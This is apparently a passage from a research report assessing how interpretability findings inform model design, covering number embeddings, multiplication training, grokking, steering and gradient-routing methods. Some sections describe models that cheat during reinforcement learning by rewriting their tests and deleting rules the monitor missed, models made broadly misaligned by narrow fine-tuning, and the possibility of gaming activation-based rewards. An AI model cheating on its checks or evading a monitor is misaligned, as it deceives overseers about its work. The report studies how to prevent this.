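With k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

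The network did no better than guessing when the team removed these five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task, so the network could have learned a different one.

The team wanted to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Their network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of its training pairs right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data and then rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five key frequencies and found that the circuit had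 been growing steadily before the jump. The jump came when weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

### Fourier features in language models

Fourier features are features that follow sine and cosine waves. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues looked for them in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it answered 99.7 per cent of new questions correctly.

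The model reached 108 by combining two kinds of evidence. Its MLPs mainly favoured numbers of about the right size, while its attention blocks mainly favoured numbers with the right remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. If the MLPs narrow the answer to between 104 and 112, and the attention blocks indicate a last digit of 8, only 108 is left.

The same network trained from scratch on these sums did not develop the waves for remainders, and it was less accurate. But when the team gave an untrained network the token embeddings (starting vectors) of a pretrained one and then trained it, it reached perfect test accuracy. This is the study's most useful result for a designer because it suggests that a good representation of numbers at the input is enough for the other layers to learn exact addition.

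*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) reports that different families of language models develop equivalent wave structures, and that strengthening these can reduce arithmetic errors. But the presence of waves is weak evidence that a model uses them for arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of several architectures, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. It also proved that a simple classifier may be unable to sort numbers by their last digit even when their embedding contains a strong wave with a period of 10. Zhou and colleagues had better evidence for GPT-2-XL. They filtered waves out of the model and found that it needed both the long and the short ones to add correctly.

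### From Fourier features to FoNE

Language models usually read a long number in pieces. GPT-4 splits 12345.6789 into five tokens and Llama 2 splits it into ten, so the model first has to reassemble the value. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, proposed to make every number a single token and to compute its embedding directly. They say that the Fourier features in pretrained models inspired the design. For a number x and a period T, their Fourier number embedding uses the pair

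φ(x, T) = ( cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T) ),

with one period for each digit: 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

To encode 37, one needs the periods 10 and 100. On the first circle, 37 makes 3.7 turns and stops at 0.7 of a turn, or 252 degrees. On the second, it stops at 0.37 of a turn, or 133.2 degrees. The embedding is therefore

( −0.309, −0.951, −0.685, 0.729 ).

The first pair gives the last digit of 37, which is 7, but it is the same for 47. The second pair distinguishes 37 from 47 but hardly distinguishes 37 from 38, because they are only 3.6 degrees apart on the second circle. On the first circle, they are 36 degrees apart.

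Adding 25 turns the first point by 180 degrees and the second by 90. They end up at 72 and 223.2 degrees, which are the positions of 62 on the two circles. The network doesn't have to carry anything from one digit to the next, because each circle can be updated separately.

The software adds these numbers to the embedding of a general "number" token. When the model writes a number, the software takes two entries of the model's final vector for each digit and picks the digit from 0 to 9 whose point on a circle best matches those two entries.

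FoNE differs from what pretrained models do. Zhou and colleagues added the longer periods because 2, 5 and 10 cannot distinguish 1 from 11. FoNE also removes the three-digit limit that existing models' tokenisers placed on single-token numbers.

Zhou and colleagues compared FoNE with ordinary tokenisers by training models from scratch to add six-digit decimal numbers. With FoNE, a model with about 38 million parameters needed 6,400 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy. The usual methods needed 409,600, 64 times as many. FoNE also used a third as many tokens per number as the tokeniser that splits numbers into chunks, and a sixth as many as the one that splits them into digits. They report that the small model beat a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters on addition, subtraction and multiplication. FoNE was also the only method in their comparison to reach 100 per cent accuracy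 on more than 100,000 test problems.

Interpretability deserves more credit here than it does for most designs that only cite it. The same researchers found the features, showed by transplanting embeddings that the input representation mattered, and then built a better representation. By the grades used earlier, this is a strong case of inspiration. Interpretability is not a working component of FoNE, since no part of FoNE inspects the model. The technique itself was not new, because researchers had already used sines and cosines to encode coordinates in images.

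### Where the learned representation falls short

FoNE's perfect scores came from models trained on one narrow kind of arithmetic. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, training small language models on ordinary text, comparisons and arithmetic at the same time, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. With FoNE, the models learned to add but struggled with multiplication and division.

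Representing numbers as angles on circles makes addition easier than multiplication. To add two numbers, a network only has to add their angles on each circle. To multiply them, it must in effect turn the angles back into digits, multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, carry, and turn the result back into angles. Kreitner and colleagues tried encoding the logarithm of each number instead, since log(xy) = log x + log y. This made multiplication easy but addition difficult, and their attempts to combine the two encodings failed.

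The BitTokens encoding gives the model the 64 binary digits that computers use to store a decimal number, and the digits of its reciprocal, which help with division. With this encoding, the model was nearly perfect at comparisons, addition, multiplication and division. Its designers derived the encoding from a list of requirements and from standard computer arithmetic, without reverse-engineering any network.

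Copying what models learn can be a mistake when designing new ones. A pretrained model learns its number embeddings mostly by predicting text, which rarely requires exact multiplication of long numbers. Even an elegant solution learned this way can be the wrong choice for a model that needs to multiply.

### Why transformers fail to learn multiplication

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) investigates why a transformer trained in the usual way to multiply two four-digit numbers gets fewer than 1 per cent of new problems right. A transformer can learn the task through a method called implicit chain-of-thought. The training examples at first include the intermediate steps of the calculation, and the trainers remove a few more steps at each pass through the data until only the question and answer remain. The researchers compared a two-layer model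 trained this way with one trained without the steps.

A smaller product illustrates what the model has to compute. To multiply 47 by 86, one can work from right to left:

- Units: 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
- Tens: 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 84. Write 4 and carry 8.
- Hundreds: 4 × 8 + 8 = 40. Write 0 and carry 4, which gives 4,042.

The totals 42, 84 and 40 are running sums. Each contains everything needed to write the current digit and calculate the next. With four-digit numbers, the running sums in the middle combine up to four products with a carry that depends on all the earlier digits. The model has to collect this information from many tokens, which the researchers call a long-range dependency.

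Probes could decode the running sum much more accurately from the successful model than from the failed one. The successful model's attention patterns showed that heads in the first layer attended to pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various tokens, and heads in the second layer retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer. The failed model lacked the right connections between the early digits and the middle of the answer. It quickly learned the answer's two rightmost digits and its leftmost digit, and later a fourth, but it never learned the four in between.

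Bai and colleagues then trained a new model without the intermediate steps but with an extra term in its loss:

L = L(next token) + λ × (mean squared error in predicting the running sums).

A linear readout on two attention heads in the second layer makes these predictions. The term rewards the heads for gathering the right products even before the model can turn them into correct digits.

| Training method | Layers | Products correct (%) |
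|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | under 1 |
| Standard | 12 | under 1 |
| Implicit chain-of-thought | 2 | 100 |
| Standard plus running-sum loss | 2 | 99 |

The researchers diagnosed the failure and then repaired it, raising accuracy from almost zero to almost perfect. A much bigger model had failed in the same way, so size was not the problem. The repair trained the model on the running sum, which is part of ordinary long multiplication, so someone who had never looked inside a network might also have suggested it. But the internal analysis gave good evidence for this choice by showing that the successful model represented the running sum and the failed one did not. The researchers also found that the successful model encoded digits with Fourier features, but they did not use this finding in the repair.

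The repaired model was no more accurate than the one trained with implicit chain-of-thought, an existing method. Training it still required someone to supply the correct running sums. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their loss applies only to this task, and they hope others will find a general remedy for long-range dependencies.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the digits in a row and having a transformer process them in a fixed number of steps, rather than from multiplication itself. If the products of all pairs of binary digits are arranged in a grid, the rest of the calculation needs only communication between neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this local rule from numbers of up to 6 bits and then correctly multiplied every tested pair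 of up to 4,096 bits.

Wei's grid already contains the products, so the network only has to move, add and carry. The result is compatible with Bai and colleagues' account of a transformer that reads digits in a row, but it suggests that changing the layout can help far more than changing the loss. Wei took the layout from the school method rather than from a decoded circuit. Wei also reports that another team raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0 to 99.9 per cent by combining training techniques, so the running-sum loss is one of several ways to make a transformer multiply.

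### Grokfast and the decoded circuit

Grokking wastes compute, because a network can go through its data thousands of times after memorising it before it generalises. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, found a way to shorten the wait. They observed that the loss on training examples falls quickly during grokking and the loss on new examples slowly. They guessed that slow, persistent changes in the weights produce the generalisation, and therefore amplified the part of the gradient that stays similar from step to step:

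new gradient = current gradient + λ × (average of recent gradients).

Suppose one weight's gradient alternates between +1 and −1, and another's is always 0.1. The average is about 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With λ = 5, the first gradient hardly changes, and the second becomes 0.6.

On multiplication modulo 97, a standard transformer needed 39,890 training steps to reach 95 per cent accuracy on new examples. With gradients averaged over 100 steps and λ = 5, it needed 2,940, about a fourteenth as many. Adding suitable weight decay cut the number of steps about 50-fold from the original, but training time fell only about 20-fold because each step took longer. A later version replaces the stored gradients with a single running average and needs much less memory.

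Lee and colleagues derived Grokfast from loss curves and signal processing, not from the circuit that Nanda and colleagues had decoded. The method treats every weight alike, whatever the network computes. It does use a Fourier transform, but on the history of the gradients during training rather than on the numbers the network adds. The decoded circuit can at most help explain the method after the fact, since a circuit that grows steadily before the jump in accuracy should benefit if training amplifies steady changes.

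The speed-up also depends on a long delay before the model generalises. Lee and colleagues sped up grokking on handwritten digits 22-fold, but grokking occurs on ordinary tasks like this only under special conditions, such as unusually large starting weights. A developer whose model generalises without this delay has much less to gain.

### Large models, calculators and longer reasoning

No major developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model that uses FoNE or the running-sum loss. Kreitner and colleagues tested BitTokens only in small models and say it needs more work before it can be used in production. Software would have to recognise numbers reliably in many notations and preserve their formatting. For example, "007" and "7" have the same value, but they are not interchangeable in text about James Bond.

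*Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) describes another practical use of Fourier features, in which a language model for recommending products encodes prices with sines and cosines. But it credits the technique to two papers from 2020, published before anyone had found such features in language models.

General models can also calculate by writing out the steps or calling a calculator. When Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models from 2025, almost all were excellent at addition, but they did well on multiplication and division only when they reasoned at length, using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single difficult calculation. Newer models may need fewer tokens, but a calculator is exact and already handles operations that nobody has taught the model to do internally.

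Calling a calculator has drawbacks too. The model must detect when a calculation is required, write the request correctly and wait for the result. It also cannot use the calculator halfway through its layers, where choosing the next word might require a quick estimate. Kreitner and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, and expect efficient number encodings to complement written reasoning rather than replace it. Anyone who believes that scale works better than built-in structure would instead expect larger models to learn the skill on their own.

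The best practical reason to encode each number as a single token may therefore be to help models read large tables, since they can use a calculator for arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found that FoNE needed an average of 149 tokens for the numbers in a table from a standard dataset, compared with 330 when each digit was a token. The saving grows with the length of the numbers. A spreadsheet of 10,000 eight-digit numbers would take 80,000 tokens as single digits and 10,000 with FoNE. In the hypothetical model that stores half a megabyte per token, the key-value cache for these numbers would shrink from about 42 gigabytes to 5.

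## Choosing what a model learns from its training data

Bai and colleagues got a transformer to multiply by adding a loss term for a quantity it had failed to compute. Developers often have the opposite problem, because training examples teach a model more than they want it to learn. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Thomas McGrath gives the example of text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. Ordinary training teaches both because each step changes the weights to lower the loss on the whole text.

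A model can learn unwanted behavior much more serious than a pirate accent. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how training on code with hidden security flaws can lead a model to suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

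The usual remedy is to change the data. McGrath concedes that this would work in the pirate example, since one could generate maths solutions in plain English. But changing the data requires someone to notice the problem first. He proposes intentional design, which means looking at what each example would change inside the model and letting training make only some of those changes.

### Splitting a gradient into features

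Goodfire's method for seeing what an example would change uses a sparse autoencoder. For each feature i, it computes

score(i) = (1/N) Σ a_i(t) × (d_i · g(t)), summed over the N tokens of the text.

Here a_i(t) is the feature's activation at token t, and d_i is its direction in the residual stream. The vector g(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, not the weights, at that token.

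Suppose a text has two tokens, "matey" and "12", and the autoencoder has one feature for maths and one for pirate speech.

| Token | Maths activation | Maths d · g | Pirate activation | Pirate d · g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "matey" | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.4 |
| "12" | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.2 |

The maths feature's score is (0 × 0 + 2 × −0.5) / 2 = −0.5. The pirate feature's score is (3 × −0.4 + 1 × −0.2) / 2 = −0.7. A negative score means the loss would fall if the feature were stronger, so training on this text tends to strengthen both features, the pirate feature more than the maths feature.

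In McGrath's example, the method found features that nobody would have thought to look for, including one for encouraging language and one for transitional phrases beginning with "So". But McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky", and its scores have limits. They describe activations, while training changes weights, and they are accurate only for small changes. They also depend on the autoencoder's features matching the ones the model uses.

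### Why deleting a direction fails

With these scores, an engineer might try to remove the pirate direction d from every gradient:

g′ = g − (g · d) d, where d has length one.

According to McGrath, this eventually fails because the model finds another way to express the concept. The training text still contains pirate words, so anything that helps predict them still lowers the loss.

For example, suppose the later layers compute a tendency to talk like a pirate as p + 0.2q, where p is the stream's size along the pirate direction and q is its size along some other direction. The model fits the training text best when this total is 1. Ordinary gradient descent changes p five times as fast as q, so p ends up at about 0.96 and q at about 0.19. If the engineer deletes the gradient for p, q keeps growing until it reaches 5. The model then talks like a pirate just as much as before, but the feature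 labelled "pirate" would no longer detect it.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines a related problem in edited models. The researchers changed the weights of five models so that they stopped refusing harmful requests or gave shorter answers, then trained them further. Only about 0.1 per cent of the new examples opposed the change to refusals. The paper reports that the models' original behaviour returned even though training had not reversed the edit.

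Removing a direction can also make a model behave worse. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a model misaligned by medical data behaved better after researchers removed its own "misalignment direction", but worse when they instead removed a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code. A direction that represents bad behaviour after one kind of training may therefore be the wrong one to remove after another.

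### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a less direct method in 2025. Preventative steering gives the model the unwanted trait during training, so that changing the weights to produce the trait would no longer lower the loss. Kaczér and colleagues describe the steps for a trait such as "evil":

1. Ask the model a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. Use another model to discard answers that do not fit the instruction.
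2. Average the activations at one layer over each set of answers, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one. The difference, e, is called a persona vector.
3. During fine-tuning, add the vector to the stream h at that layer, h̃ = h + αe, where α sets the strength.
4. Stop adding it when training ends.

In a simplified case, the data fit best when the trait has a strength of 3. If the weights supply w and the persona vector supplies s, the loss is

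L = ½ (w + s − 3)²,

and its gradient with respect to w is w + s − 3. Without steering, w rises from 0 to 3. With s = 3, the gradient is zero from the start, so w stays at 0 and the trait disappears when the steering stops. With s = 2, the model still learns a third of the trait.

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security, that are known to cause emergent misalignment. They also tested whether the models could still learn harmless tasks. Preventative steering worked very well against emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates given answers, and the models' output stayed coherent. But in reinforcement learning, steering could stop the model from learning the task at all. This is likely because the model learns from its own attempts, and a model steered towards bad behaviour may produce too few good ones.

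The method that did best overall in tests by Kaczér and colleagues mixed in ordinary training examples on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than an aligned one. It did not use activations. The researchers designed this method themselves, but the result shows that careful data selection is a serious alternative to methods that use activations.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on data that encourages sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination, and gradually increased the steering. Scores on the MMLU exam changed by at most 2.1 points as steering increased, so little capability was lost. But steering only partly prevented the unwanted traits. Fine-tuning without steering produced the unwanted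 trait in 89 to 100 per cent of cases. The strongest steering cut sycophancy to between 28 and 76 per cent, depending on the model, and reduced hallucination much less. The table gives the results for hallucination, along with the share of harmful requests that succeeded in HarmBench, a standard test.

| Model | Hallucination with strongest steering (%) | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering (%) | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest steering (%) |
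|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Steering against hallucination thus changed the models' refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, but the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may mostly have counteracted that damage. Steering against sycophancy, however, made Llama slightly more willing to answer harmful requests, whose success rate rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. Every figure comes from a single training run.

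### Can a prompt do the same job?

In 2025, two groups separately proposed a simpler way to supply a trait temporarily, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers add an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leave it out after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this is easier than preventative steering because only the prompt changes. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found no significant difference between models trained this way and ordinarily fine-tuned models in their scores on MMLU or GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

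Inoculation prompting has also worked outside small experiments. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in production reinforcement learning. However, it works poorly if no prompt can bring out the trait, for instance because the model refuses or lacks the ability. It can also leave triggers behind, so that a prompt that resembles the training instruction, or even negates it, can bring the bad behaviour back.

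Persona vectors may be more useful when prompts cannot reliably produce the trait. Riché and colleagues tested three such situations, and preventative steering did well in two of them. In most other cases, one extra sentence in the prompt does nearly as well, so developers would need a good reason to extract a vector and choose a layer.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, removes the unwanted concept during training instead of adding it. The researchers first choose a set of directions u_1, u_2, … that represent the concept. These have length one and are mutually orthogonal. At every training step, the software replaces the stream h with

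h′ = h − Σ (h · u_j) u_j.

If the stream is (3, 4) and the concept's direction is (0, 1), removing the component along that direction during training gives the later layers (3, 0). After training, the model runs without this step.

Deleting part of a gradient leaves the concept in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it. Concept ablation removes it from the stream as well, so the model has to fit the training text without it. Both methods can fail, though, if the model can represent the concept along a direction that the researchers did not choose.

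Riché and colleagues compared the method with alternatives in nine experiments on five families of models. Each set of training data contained one trait the model should learn and one it should not. In one experiment, the model was trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than either preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

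These averages are very uncertain, and the method that came out ahead was Riché and colleagues' own. They first train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it while the model learns the task, then remove it. In one experiment, the training answers were in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, and the models never saw an unencoded French word. With the adapter, the models learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

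*BLOCK-EM* (2026) relies more directly on interpretability. It compares a model before and after harmful fine-tuning to find a few sparse-autoencoder features that help cause the misalignment, then blocks those features during training. Researchers don't have to name the concept in advance, but they do have to train a misaligned model first.

Persona vectors and ablated directions are working components of training by the grades used earlier. But the experiments show that interpretability's contribution is often modest, because prompts or data alone can achieve much of the same effect.

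### Gradient routing

The methods so far try to prevent a model from learning something. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let the model learn it but control where in the network the knowledge goes, so that they can delete it later. They describe three steps:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the whole network on all the data. When a token belongs to the unwanted topic, block or reduce the gradients to the original neurons, so that mostly the new ones learn from it.
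3. Delete the new neurons, and train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

The unwanted knowledge collects in the new neurons even when the labels are incomplete. In one experiment, the team restricted what a model with 303 million parameters learned from the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which the team had labelled. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and suggest that once the reserved part of the network helps to predict related tokens, the rest has less to learn from them.

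Their largest experiment tried to remove knowledge of viruses from a model with 700 million parameters by routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first badly damaged the model's general ability, raising the loss by 1.94 on ordinary educational text and by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology. The researchers then trained the model briefly on ordinary text, and after that on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. The loss ended only 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.18 above it on biology. A rise of 0.18 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 17 per cent less probability, so it had lost some of its knowledge of the topic but far from all of it.

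Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by directly blocking updates to the weights. They also switched off the reserved part while training on some of the ordinary text, so the model learned to work without it. To try to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

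At the same performance on general topics, the model knew less biology than one trained without the biology articles. This is because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, and part of that ended up in the reserved neurons. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model in biology, whereas a model that had unlearned biology after normal training needed only 13 million. The main drawback was a higher loss on general topics, equivalent to training with 5 to 6 per cent less compute.

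*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which already contain separate, removable MLPs. Text on the hazardous topic updates only designated experts and the routers that choose between experts.

### When a model learns to cheat

Routing can also improve training when a model learns to cheat instead of doing its task. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a number game. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression with a certain value. It returned both a solution and the code that tests it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor detected one kind of cheating but missed the others.

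When the team penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped that kind of cheating. But in about 26 per cent of attempts, it now deleted the rule that it could use each number only once, and the monitor did not detect this. Preventative steering reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

Ward and colleagues then added two sets of neurons to the model and let attempts flagged by the monitor update only one set. After they deleted that set, cheating of every kind fell to almost zero. On a version of the game that did not allow cheating, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

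Routing did not cause this gain in capability. A model with the same added neurons but no routing improved by about the same amount, and it cheated in 22 per cent of attempts. In several other environments, the routed model was worse at its task than one trained with a penalty. Some useful skills may end up in the neurons that the engineers delete.

Gradient routing draws little on findings about how trained models work, because the engineer decides in advance where knowledge should go and does not have to discover where it is. Cloud and colleagues argue that fully understanding a network is unnecessary if one can control the few mechanisms that matter for safety. Gradient routing is closer to building a readable model than to applying a discovery about how models work, and as with other readable models, performance usually drops somewhat.

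### Patterning

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) change the training data but not the training process. They aim to calculate which examples would produce a chosen internal structure. This is close to one of the benefits that Sharkey and colleagues forecast, which was choosing training data by its effect on the model.

Wang and Murfet start from a trained model and measure how much each part would respond to slightly more of a certain kind of text. They call this response the part's susceptibility. To estimate it, they sample many slightly altered versions of the model's weights and check whether the loss on a given token varies together with the loss contributed by that part. If χ is the table of all susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the internal measurements by

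dμ = χ dh.

To obtain a desired change dμ, one solves the equation in reverse for the change in the data, dh = χ⁺ dμ. The pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the smallest suitable change.

Suppose there are two circuits and two kinds of text. Each kind of text affects the measurement of its own circuit with strength 0.4 and that of the other with strength 0.1. Raising the first measurement by 0.15 without changing the second requires 40 per cent more weight on the first kind of text and 10 per cent less on the second. The first measurement then changes by 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, and the second by 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.

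Their first test used the induction circuit in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. The measurements identified tokens that complete a phrase seen earlier in the text, and the team trained new models with these tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times their normal weight in the loss. Induction heads hardly formed at zero weight and formed sooner at double or quadruple weight. Models trained with normal weight usually had one induction head, while those trained with quadruple weight often had three.

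The second test was to choose between two algorithms that fit the same training data perfectly. Small transformers had to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets of each type.

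Wang and Murfet tried to influence the choice by making one of the algorithms more complex. They measure complexity by how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss:

λ = −log₂( volume within ε/2 of the lowest loss / volume within ε ), for very small ε.

If halving ε leaves a quarter of the volume, λ is 2, and if it leaves a thirty-second, λ is 5. Theory predicts that when two solutions fit the data equally well, training will tend to favour the one with the lower λ.

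The team trained 100 models on each of three datasets and tested them on the strings that training had left out. With the original data, the models averaged 31.0 per cent, because most of them counted. Adding strings that were nested except for two extra closing brackets made nesting more complex, as intended. All 100 models learned to count, and their average fell to 0.4 per cent. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised the average to 49.7 per cent. The team had expected these strings to work by making counting more complex, but they instead made nesting much simpler.

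Both tests show that measurements of a model's internals can help researchers choose data that changes what later models learn. The equation is reliable only for small changes in the data, as the unexpected result suggests. The models were also tiny, and estimating susceptibilities for a large one would take much more work.

### Learning with less data or memory

Most of these experiments tried to keep something bad out of a model. A developer who mainly wants cheaper training needs to know whether interpretability can reduce the data or memory required. Wang and Murfet made induction heads grow faster, which is encouraging, but they did it by giving the relevant tokens more weight. A circuit may form sooner without reducing the training that the model as a whole needs.

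A clearer saving in training data comes from robotics. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agia and colleagues that used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model's predictions. Agia's team removed harmful demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data. Influence functions count as interpretability in a broad sense, but they connect examples to predictions without explaining the circuits in between, so mechanistic interpretability deserves little credit for this result.

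Representation fine-tuning, from 2024, owes more to interpretability. The usual way to fine-tune a model with less compute is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Representation fine-tuning also freezes the weights, but it learns small changes to the model's activations. Orgad and colleagues write that findings from interpretability inspired the method. It gets the same grade as FoNE, the number encoding, because it can work without anyone knowing what the altered activations mean.

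In November 2025, Goodfire also published research that uses the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights change, to separate memorisation from reasoning. If the separation were clean enough, a developer might be able to remove memorised text from a model and keep its ability to reason.

### Goodfire's claim about sample efficiency

McGrath argues that, besides removing bad habits, intentional design will let models learn from far fewer examples, because people could explain in words what is wrong. A thumbs-down on the pirate's maths solution makes everything in it less likely, including the correct algebra. A person who comments "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" identifies exactly what to change. If software could match that comment to feature labels, training could weaken pirate speech and still strengthen maths from a single example.

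The argument is plausible, but the essay includes no measurement of how many examples this would save. McGrath uses a pirate example to illustrate how to split a gradient and says that algorithms exist for learning only the wanted part, but he presents no comparison with ordinary training. He says Goodfire's current techniques can shape "relatively simple behaviors" and lists unsolved problems, such as features changing meaning during training.

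Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the idea. Its business is developing and applying interpretability, and it announced its Series B funding round in the same month as the essay. This is a reason to give more weight to tests by outsiders, though it does not make McGrath wrong.

Outside researchers have tested some of the methods that McGrath names as inspirations. Kaczér, Riché, Tang and their colleagues all found that preventative steering can suppress an unwanted trait to some degree, usually with little loss of general ability. But they measured how well a model avoids learning something, not how fast it learns everything else. Where researchers have measured the effect on ordinary learning, they have often found drawbacks, such as the compute penalty of 5 to 6 per cent in the Wikipedia experiment or the failures in reinforcement learning.

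One could test the claim fairly easily by training two copies of a model on the same examples, one of them with intentional design, and counting how many examples each needs to reach a given accuracy. The comparison should include the compute for training the autoencoder, labelling its features and scoring every example. A method that halves the number of examples but doubles the compute per example would save no compute, although it could still be valuable in fields like medicine, where experts have to write the examples.

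## Internal signals as rewards and the cost to independent checking

Goodfire's first published demonstration of intentional design addressed hallucinations rather than sample efficiency. The company used a model's own activations to grade its answers during reinforcement learning. This grading takes little compute, but it trains the model on the kind of signal that many safety researchers want to keep for testing.

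### Why a probe can make a cheap reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the better answers more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward r with the others for the same question:

advantage = (r − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If the model tries a maths problem four times and succeeds once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

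A program can check a sum with almost no compute, but checking a biography requires someone to pick out each claim, look for evidence and decide whether the claim holds up. A language model with web search can do this, but running it on every answer in a long training run costs too much. A developer can instead collect careful labels once, train a probe to predict them from activations, and use the probe to grade new answers at very little cost.

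The method requires the activations to contain information that the model fails to use when it generates text. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's website summary of the work, suggests why this might happen. The model may be uncertain whether the user wants facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or the parts of the network that check facts may have too little influence on the output.

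### Goodfire's experiment

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers in fields such as law and history. A stronger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted the factual claims from Gemma's answers and checked them with web search. The team used Gemini's labels to train four probes. One finds claims in the text, another estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination, and the other two grade Gemma's attempts to retract or correct a claim.

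Suppose Gemma writes that Marie Curie was born in Kraków, and the hallucination probe flags the city. The software asks Gemma, in a separate context, whether it wants to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Gemma might reply that it is unsure of the city, or that she was born in Warsaw. The reward for the reply is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score.

The original Gemma scores each reply's legibility and relevance from its text. If those scores are 1 and 0.9, and the correction probe gives 0.8, the reward is their product, 0.72. A reply that scores high on the probe but makes no sense gets almost no reward. Because retracting is easier to learn than correcting, the team also adjusted the rewards to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

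During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the student (the model being trained). If the probes read the student's own activations, the student could increase its reward by changing how it represents a false claim while still making the claim. With a frozen copy, the same text always gets the same score, so the student can increase its reward only by changing what it writes.

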